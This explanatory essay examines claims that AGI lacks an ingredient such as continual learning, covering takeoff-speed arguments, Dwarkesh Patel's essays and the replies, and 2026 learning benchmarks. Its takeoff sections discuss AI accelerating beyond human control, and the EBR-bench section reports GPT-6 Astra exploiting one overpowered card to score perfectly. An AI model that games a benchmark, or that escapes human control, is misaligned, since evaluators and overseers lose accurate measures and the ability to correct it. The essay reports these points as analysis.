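# Claims that general AI still needs a missing ingredient, and what they imply about a sudden jump

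## What a missing-ingredient claim says, and when it would imply a sudden jump

A missing-ingredient claim is the claim that scaling up current methods will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, because some specific capability or method is absent. Most well-known AI systems of the mid-2020s, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to be useful. Between 2024 and 2026, several prominent researchers argued that this approach will not lead to AGI, however much computing power companies use, and each named something that was missing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed to a model of the physical world. Others pointed to learning on the job, or to the ability to invent a program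 for an unfamiliar problem.

The claim that general AI still needs a missing ingredient doesn't by itself imply that AGI is a long way off or that it could come very suddenly, though people have drawn both conclusions. Those who think it could come suddenly reason that the ingredient would be added to systems that already have knowledge of medicine, law and programming.

### How developers make an LLM

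A neural network is a long series of calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text cut into word fragments called tokens. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because they all help it predict the next token. It does not store the text itself. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society,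 describes LLM memory as reconstructive, meaning that the model rebuilds a fact from information spread across the network and can rebuild it wrongly.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something grades them, and training makes the better-graded kind more likely. At first the graders were mostly people, thousands of them, and their cost became a bottleneck. Developers have since relied more on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Models trained this way learned to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. A paradigm is a basic recipe for building AI. The current one is to pretrain a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, on text and then refine it with reinforcement learning.

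After training, the weights normally stop changing. One set of weights serves millions of users, so anything the model learned from one customer, including errors and private data, would reach everyone. Training a network on new material also tends to erase old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. And safety tests of one version don't cover what it might become if it kept learning. The model can still adapt to the material in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning, but that adaptation disappears with the input unless other software saves notes and feeds them back in later.

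### How common the claim is

The number that sceptics cite most comes from the same AAAI report, published in March 2025. AAAI supplemented the work of its 24 panel members with a survey of its wider community, which got 475 responses. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's remark that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs".

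The 76% figure provides limited support. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. The questions for each chapter were optional (just over 55% of respondents took the ones on reasoning, and 31% the ones on robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller group than all respondents. The wording of the question is a bigger limitation, because it covered all current approaches and specified neither a date nor the size of the gap. A researcher who thinks one modest addition to LLMs will produce AGI by 2028 should answer "unlikely", as should one who thinks AGI is a century away.

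Some of the answers are also dated. Nearly 62% of those who took the question thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic like those AI researchers wrote before neural networks took over. Over the next two years, reasoning improved mainly through more reinforcement learning on neural networks.

The closest thing to an update is the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, from November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, judged that it was now running short of new high-quality data and affordable computing power, and expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This was a panel of 12 people, not a poll. It is also not independent of the AAAI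 exercise, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, sat on the AAAI panel, and its member Peter Norvig contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still disagree widely.

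*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human level to far beyond it, gives a fairly simple argument that scaling might be enough. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, planning is a search through possible futures, and more computing power allows more search. The paper also gives a reason for doubt, which is that the number of possibilities explodes for some classes of problem. A puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ candidate solutions, so doubling the computing power lets a brute-force search handle only one more choice, and progress has to come from a cleverer method. Nobody knows how much of general intelligence involves problems like this, and the paper leaves the question open.

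### What AI could do by December 2026

By December 2026 the strongest LLM-based agents could often complete programming jobs that would take a professional a day or longer, and they had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Stanford panel still found no sign of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

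Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly predicted too much, and not by a wide margin. In March 2025, Todd had argued that four things would keep working through 2028, and so far they have: pretraining, reinforcement learning, using more computation on each answer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. This seems to conflict with the Stanford panel's view that scaling is reaching its limits, but both can be right, because the panel looked at the cost and supply of inputs and Todd looked at the results.

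Todd's list also shows that the meaning of "scaling" has broadened. In 2022 it mostly meant bigger pretraining runs, but by 2026 it also covered three other methods. A sceptic in 2023 could fairly have called at least one of these, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, a missing ingredient. That method mattered a lot, and people still called the resulting models LLMs.

### Fast takeoff and slow takeoff

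Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff takes days to months and gives little warning, while a slow one comes after years of visible, growing effects. People have never used these terms quite consistently. According to AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Much of what people now call slow takeoff would be moderate on his scale.

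Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a numerical test of takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year and so doubles roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be unprecedented. He is less committed to a slow takeoff than his reputation suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on Christiano's debate with the fast-takeoff theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

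The test has a weakness, which *A slow takeoff might still look fast* brings out with a toy model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Holding human output fixed at 1 gives this:

| Years from parity with humans | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
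| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| +1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before parity, and ordinary growth in the human part is enough to complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes only afterwards, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But three years before parity AI is adding about 2% to output, which an economist might attribute to a good year, so most of the warning comes in the last two years.

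Smooth progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that. The post's summary of the forecast doesn't include a missing ingredient.

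### Why "something is missing" does not mean "a jump is coming"

Sarma and colleagues rightly separate the dispute over whether current approaches are sufficient from the dispute over how fast takeoff would be.

An ingredient can be a major insight without causing a sudden jump in capabilities. The transformer was as big an idea as any the field has had this century, and it was first used for machine translation. The public noticed five years later, when ChatGPT appeared, but anyone following the research could watch the series of larger and more expensive models that came before it. Researchers call progress lumpy when it comes mostly from a few large insights, and granular when it comes from many small ones. The transformer was one of the large insights, but the capabilities built on it rose fairly steadily.

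A small missing ingredient can also cause a jump. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a set of wiki notes on takeoff arguments, distinguishes a "secret sauce", a large conceptual breakthrough, from a "missing gear", a minor part without which the rest of the system does little. It also describes a looser version, the payoff threshold, which doesn't assume what the last piece is. In this version, an AI just below some level is no help with AI research, an AI just above it can take over part of the work, and the first project to pass that level gains a growing lead over the others.

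The main evidence for missing gears comes from biology. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a limited number of changes, yet the results differ enormously. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, argues that John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as a typical professor's, so a few design tweaks may be worth a great deal, and a small project could find them first. This is decent evidence that small differences can matter, but weaker evidence that a laboratory would find one suddenly, since von Neumann was one person among billions.

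Adding a missing ingredient could cause a sudden jump if there is a capability overhang, meaning abilities that already exist but have little effect until the missing one is added. For example, a model might have more medical knowledge than any doctor and still be a poor colleague because it forgets each day's work. Fixing its memory would make that knowledge and its other abilities useful if memory were the only obstacle, but would help much less if there were others.

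### Four questions

Whether a particular ingredient would bring a jump depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What is missing? A claim that LLMs lack "understanding" is hard to test, and a claim that they cannot keep a skill after deployment is easy to test. The number of missing things matters as well. The AAAI panel's list, as The Decoder gives it, includes long-term planning, continual learning (lasting learning after deployment, without loss of old skills), episodic memory, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. If the value of a system is roughly the sum of such abilities, five of them arriving over several years make five moderate steps. If it is closer to their product, so that a zero anywhere gives zero overall, nothing much happens until the fifth arrives, and then everything does.

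2. Can developers add it to an existing model? A bolt-on could take effect within weeks, on top of all that the model already knows. An ingredient that requires training a new model from the start needs months of computing and probably a run of smaller trials first, and people inside the company, at least, would see it coming.

3. Would the first working version be weak or strong? New methods usually start out worse than the mature ones they later replace, which leaves time to watch them improve. An overhang is the main reason to expect an exception.

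4. How many groups would have it, and how soon? Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that if LLM scaling ever stalls, the leading companies will spend a few months trying out the new-paradigm proposals they already have lying around, and scaling will then resume from where it stopped. On that account several companies would have the ingredient at about the same time. A secret held by one group is a different matter, and the length of its lead counts for more the faster AI can improve itself. In a passage that the missing-gear notes quote, Yudkowsky imagines a lead of seven days growing into a gulf that no competitor can cross.

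The speed of AI research also bears on that last question. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories chose to sign, so, like the AAAI respondents, they are not a random sample. But they described how capability could rise suddenly without a missing ingredient. If some ingredient does turn out to be necessary, automated researchers would presumably find it sooner, and rival companies with automated researchers would copy it faster.

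## Dwarkesh Patel on learning on the job, and the 2026 tests of it

Continual learning is one of the easier missing ingredients to test for, and several groups built tests of it in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers but isn't one himself, did much to popularize the claim that LLMs need it. He set out the claim in two essays in 2025.

### The essay of June 2025

On the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools to clean up transcripts, find clips worth posting and help him write essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks, which LLMs ought to be good at, but he rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that the results didn't improve with use. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model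 starts each session with the abilities it had at release, and the user can only keep rewriting the instructions.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

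Patel granted that models adapt within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first four paragraphs or so would be bad, and he would rewrite them himself. Its suggestions then improved because his rewrites were in its context. But this in-context learning was lost when the session ended. Some products extend a session by having the model periodically summarise it and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Patel expected summaries to lose too much in most kinds of work. Even in programming, he had seen Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, undo an optimisation that he and it had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

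Patel concluded from this that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because data on these jobs is easy to collect.

He then named two dates on which he would take an even bet. The first was 2028, for an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices. The second was 2032, for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He stressed that his uncertainty was very wide, and he considered superhuman AI by 2028 plausible.

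### The essay of December 2025

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which models rehearse skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, training each skill in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start work.

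He illustrated the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that he could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed that he could, but argued that other laboratories prepare their slides differently and that the biologist makes many other small judgements that change from day to day. In his view, building a training pipeline for each of these tasks would cost more than it saved, and human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

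Patel anticipated two replies. The first was that companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to learn from experience. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. He added that companies following this plan would have little need to teach models to make consultants' slides. The second reply was that teaching a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy learn it. He accepted this for common tools, but thought most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

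The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime. If the learner came later than expected, a company without training the skills itself would lose customers to a rival that had trained them. The spending is decent evidence that companies didn't expect such a learner within months, but weak evidence about whether they expected one in 2028 or 2035.

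His point about revenue is harder to answer. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI companies' revenue at roughly a ten-thousandth of that. The usual explanation for the gap is that businesses adopt new technology slowly. Patel replied that a model as capable as a good employee would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read the company's messages in minutes and the company could copy a model it already trusted.

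Patel's forecast barely changed. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, and a human-level version to take another five to ten years, arriving between about 2030 and 2035. He expected it to develop like in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to work in 2020 and which researchers were still improving five years later. He also predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning, and that he would then be saying AGI needed other things too, so he doesn't claim that continual learning is the last ingredient.

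### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, commented within days of the June essay that he agreed with most of it. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expected AI to speed up AI research before then, so that inventions that feel as though they belong in 2032 would arrive early. In his scenario, developers train the model further on recent work data every week, and then every day. Better methods replace this clumsy solution within the year, without a single moment of discovery.

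Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's median of 2032 for "things going crazy" but disputed Patel's diagnosis. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models do this worse because they judge their own work poorly and learn little from each example. Both abilities had been improving, and Greenblatt considered the gaps differences of degree. If he is right, no ingredient is strictly missing. He also thought that something other than learning on the job was the bottleneck for most useful tasks. In programming, agents still did worse than people given only three hours, which leaves little time to learn on the job.

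Greenblatt added a calculation that shows why the degree matters. He put the computation a human brain does in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon. A model that learned as much per operation as a person would get more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning from one such run. He inferred that if anyone matched human learning using as little computation as a human brain, vastly superhuman AI would follow almost at once. He expected full automation of AI research to come first.

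Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, also in June 2025. He said he would be inclined to bet that both of Patel's dates were too late. Much of what Patel described looked to him like a problem of technique. If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. To avoid forgetting why it made an optimisation, the model can write the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do. Mowshowitz also pointed out that people need a lot of training, such as a doctor's four years in medical school and several more in a residency that has to be subsidised, and that hardly anyone had yet put comparable effort into one AI worker.

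Patel and Mowshowitz also disagreed over how long it takes to turn an idea into a working system, which affects how suddenly a solution would arrive. Patel noted that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, although the method seems simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz thought most of that time was spent having the idea and committing to it, and that implementation took about four months once people knew it worked.

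Two Anthropic employees were more optimistic than Patel. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

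People who expected a solution disagreed about what it would be. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought this was the kind of limitation that holds until someone discovers "a magic trick", as happened with reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought developers would get something indistinguishable from human learning by continuing to scale, without a new idea.

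With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true in any sense that Patel would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that top its index of general capability. The tasks tested more than learning, and Greenblatt would say something else was probably holding the models back. Still, the prediction looks less rash than it did in the summer, because some models have since begun to improve with practice.

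### Continual Learning Bench

A model that does well on the fortieth task in a series may have learned from the first 39, or it may have been good all along. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these cases by running each system twice on the same sequence of tasks, once with its history from earlier tasks and once without it. They call the difference between the two scores the gain.

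The benchmark, published in June 2026, covers six domains, with 301 tasks in all:

- fixing 19 issues in one shared codebase
- working out which radio channels are in use from 90 successive scans
- estimating patients' survival from 20 clinical studies that define their variables inconsistently
- answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- playing 120 rounds of poker against an opponent with a fixed, exploitable strategy
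- making 12 forecasts of furniture sales

Each sequence has some hidden pattern that no model could know from its training. In the database, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and the column names are cryptic. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers the conventions should need fewer as it goes on. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, and the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

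To combine the domains, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

They also report a normalised reward, which uses the same formula except that it puts every system on one scale by measuring from the score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, without memory. These are five of the 12 results in the paper:

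| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Plain in-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |

In the first row, the system keeps the whole history in the model's input. The gain of 25.4% means that the history closed about a quarter of the gap between Sonnet's score without memory and a perfect score. The reward is a little lower than the gain because Sonnet without memory starts slightly behind GPT-5.4. As a rough illustration, if the six domains are treated as one, with GPT-5.4 without memory at 0 and a perfect score at 100, Sonnet starts at about −4 and finishes at about 22. In the second row, the two percentages are equal because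 GPT-5.4 is compared with itself. In the last row, Sonnet keeps a notepad instead of the full history, and on the same scale it starts at about −18 and finishes at 3.5. It learned a fair amount, but it started so far behind that it finished barely ahead of GPT-5.4 without memory.

The other two systems manage memory with separate software. Mem0 extracts facts after each step and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next. ACE keeps a playbook and updates it after each task. ACE cost more than three times as much as plain in-context learning with the same model and gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, which tend to store false generalisations and outdated beliefs.

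That conclusion is sound for reward but less so for gain. In the paper, Mem0 and plain in-context learning are level on gain with GPT-5.4, and on the live leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 leads by 0.224 to 0.189. The short sequences also favour plain in-context learning, because a model can keep the history of 40 database questions in its context but not six months of a video editor's work. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that the sequences are shorter than the longest deployments people care about.

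Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement. It learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in poker, programming and the clinical studies, where spurious correlations seem to have misled it. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it after feedback showed it was wrong. However, the newest model on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026.

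### EBR-bench

Epoch AI's test is closer to Patel's saxophone lesson. Agents repeatedly play the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, and only the last few attempts count. Epoch AI picked the game because it is too obscure for models to have memorised and relies more on cards and text than on spatial reasoning. Each agent gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and can keep notes between attempts. The score is the number of objectives completed out of 21.

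The first results came out on 1 July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the game 30 times without improving. They stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The report shows where the learning failed. In the game, fatigue moves cards out of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5, which allows about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which allowed fewer than eight, mostly because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue. They also experimented little. Players build a 24-card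 deck before each attempt, and the best deck can score perhaps twice what the worst can. A coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but each model used its most-used type for between half and all of its practice games.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide based on everything an experienced player could think of. With it, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggested that they couldn't have used good notes even if they had written them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

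Generality Labs, which Epoch AI had hired to audit the benchmark, reviewed this version at the end of July. It praised the game but thought the set-up held the models back. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditors proposed forcing them to reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. It did adopt a better measure of learning, which compares the better of two scores after eight practice games with the better of two scores without practice.

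In the autumn, GPT-6 Astra made the benchmark much less useful for a while. Epoch AI reported on 7 October that the model had reached a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting it fully, and the best human player in Epoch AI's experiments had also exploited it. Epoch AI still banned the card, because it wanted to measure learning in general and not whether a model can find one trick. That is reasonable for a benchmark, although an employee who found a legitimate shortcut like this would get credit for it. The ban barely affected the other leading models that Epoch AI re-tested.

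Scores now rise with practice, whereas in July the measured effect was zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after practice than without it in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. A later analysis by Benjamin Ou, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

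The comparison with humans is rough. Thirteen people completed Epoch AI's experiment, with up to 60 paid hours each, and the best scored 21 out of 21. Epoch AI measures a person's learning by comparing their last two games with their first two, because a person can play the game for the first time only once. For an AI, it compares two separate runs. The people knew that their early games wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger, though Epoch AI read the transcripts and saw nobody wasting those games.

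### EdgeBench

On 7 July, six days after Epoch AI reported that models didn't improve with practice, a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published a very different result. *EdgeBench* (2026) consists of 134 tasks on which an agent can work for at least 12 hours. They include reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves, rewriting large codebases and solving optimisation problems such as scheduling, as well as work on legal and financial documents, machine-checked proofs and games. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. The team tested five models on the tasks and recorded about 38,000 hours of agent activity across all its experiments.

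Agents get feedback by running their own tests, as often as they like, in their workspace and by submitting work to a separate judge, which grades it against hidden criteria and returns a score or a diagnosis. The learning curve plots the best score so far against time.

Averaged over all the tasks, these curves follow a formula closely:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is a log-sigmoid, which is S-shaped when each equal step along the time axis is a doubling. If β is 1, an agent that is halfway to its ceiling after one hour is two thirds of the way there after two hours, four fifths after four hours, and eight ninths after eight hours. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after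 eight and 51.3 after 12, so about three quarters of its final score came in the first two hours.

The ByteDance team explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, where unlocking one helps to unlock its neighbours. Progress is slow at first because little has been unlocked to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. If *x* is the share already unlocked, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x). They argue that progress should be measured against the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty multiplies the search needed.

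The log-sigmoid fit is excellent, and the first 6.5 hours predict the rest well. But the paper overstates the result a little by calling it a scaling law. The smoothness comes from averaging, since single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps. Other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The data show that progress levels off in an S-shape, but they give little reason to prefer this curve or the theory behind it.

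The team also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months. To separate learning from prior knowledge, they measured how much each model's score rose in two hours on 18 tasks where all models' first attempts scored similarly, at about 7 out of 100. Between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, this gain grew about eightfold. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved the score. The trend covers only seven months and a small set of tasks, and it can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100. A model could also gain more in two hours because it is a better programmer, not a better learner, and the similar first attempts only partly rule that out.

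A more direct test of learning gave a smaller effect. On 17 tasks, the team compared one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience added about seven points. An agent would get much of the rise in an EdgeBench curve by trying repeatedly and keeping its best result.

### Why the results look contradictory

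The difference comes from what carries over and from the feedback. It can't come from the models, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 appear in both the July EBR-bench report and EdgeBench.

In EdgeBench the agent works on one task and keeps its work throughout. After three hours it has a working program, test results and a graded score, and it can improve the program a piece at a time. If a change makes things worse, the agent can undo it, and the best-so-far score can't fall. The improvement that accumulates is mostly in the program. In EBR-bench each game starts from nothing, so the agent can improve its results only by playing better, and whatever it has learned must survive in its notes and summaries. Continual Learning Bench is in between, because each task is new but the plain in-context system can still see everything that happened before.

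Feedback differs just as much. An EdgeBench agent can submit its work and get a calibrated verdict, in some tasks with a separate score for each component. In the gravitational-wave task, one agent made 224 submissions. Only 27 of them raised its best score noticeably, but the agent could see from the component scores which part to fix next. Agents playing Earthborne Rangers get no such verdicts. They have to discover what the 21 objectives are, and they can't tell from a bad game whether the deck, the route or one careless round was to blame. This is close to the first weakness Greenblatt named, poor judgement of one's own work. Most office jobs are more like the board game than EdgeBench in this respect.

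EdgeBench therefore doesn't count against Patel, who had already said that models get better during a session. The autumn results on EBR-bench are some evidence against him, because models learned more from notes than the saxophone comparison implied, at least in a game made of text and cards. The improvement also came with new general-purpose models, and Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice. That fits Lambert's and Greenblatt's views better than it fits Buterin's magic trick.

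Ten board games provide far less experience than the six months Patel's video editor accumulates with one employer, and none of the three tests runs for anything like that long. None lets copies of a model pool what they learn in different jobs, which Patel expects to matter most. In all three, the agents stored what they learned outside the network, in the model's input, its notes or its files. Asawa and colleagues left out methods that change the weights and hope that other researchers will add them.

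## Published research on memory and continual learning in language models

Researchers have worked for years on a harder version of continual learning, in which the model stores what it learns in its weights rather than in notes or files. The *'continual learning' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists papers on it from every year since 2016. If continual learning is a missing ingredient, this research should give some sign of whether it will arrive all at once. So far it seems to be arriving in small steps, and nobody has publicly shown any of them working in a frontier model.

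The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sorts methods by when a system learns, where it stores what it learns, and how it makes the update. The storage location matters most here because it largely determines what survives the end of a session and what might get overwritten.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because one set of weights has to serve every task. For example, a model might have only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and take a pair of numbers as input. Its answer is w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second. Task A is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), and Task B is to answer 3 when it is (1, 0).

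Both weights start at zero. Training on task A raises them equally until both equal 1, which gives the right answer of 2. Training on task B then raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the answer. The model now gets task B right, but on task A it answers 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The model can solve both tasks exactly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training on a mixture of the two would have found these weights. Training on B alone provides no signal to change w₂.

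The standard remedies each have a drawback. Replay keeps old examples and mixes them into the new training, which works in the example but takes a lot of computation when the old material is trillions of tokens. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers proposed in 2016, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty is as strong as the pull of task B, w₁ settles at 2, and the model answers 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so it is wrong by one on both. A third remedy freezes the old weights and adds new ones. In the example, an extra weight that adds 2 to the answer on task B alone solves both tasks, provided the system can tell which task it is facing.

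Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question the common assumption that a lifelong learner should retain everything, since doing so can interfere with adapting. If the right answer to a task has changed since training, a method that protects the old answer does harm. Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem that Richard Sutton's group addresses with a method called continual backpropagation.

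### Notes and adapters

The simplest place to keep new knowledge is the model's input or saved notes. Storing it there leaves old skills intact, and anyone can read a bad note and delete it. Some methods improve the notes automatically. GEPA, for example, rewrites the model's instructions, tests the variants and keeps the best one.

The next option is to freeze the original weights and add a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of a neural network is a large table of weights, perhaps 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps this table fixed and learns two thin tables, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. The two thin tables contain about 524,000 numbers, 3% as many as the original. An adapter takes few resources to train and store, and developers can remove it if it causes trouble.

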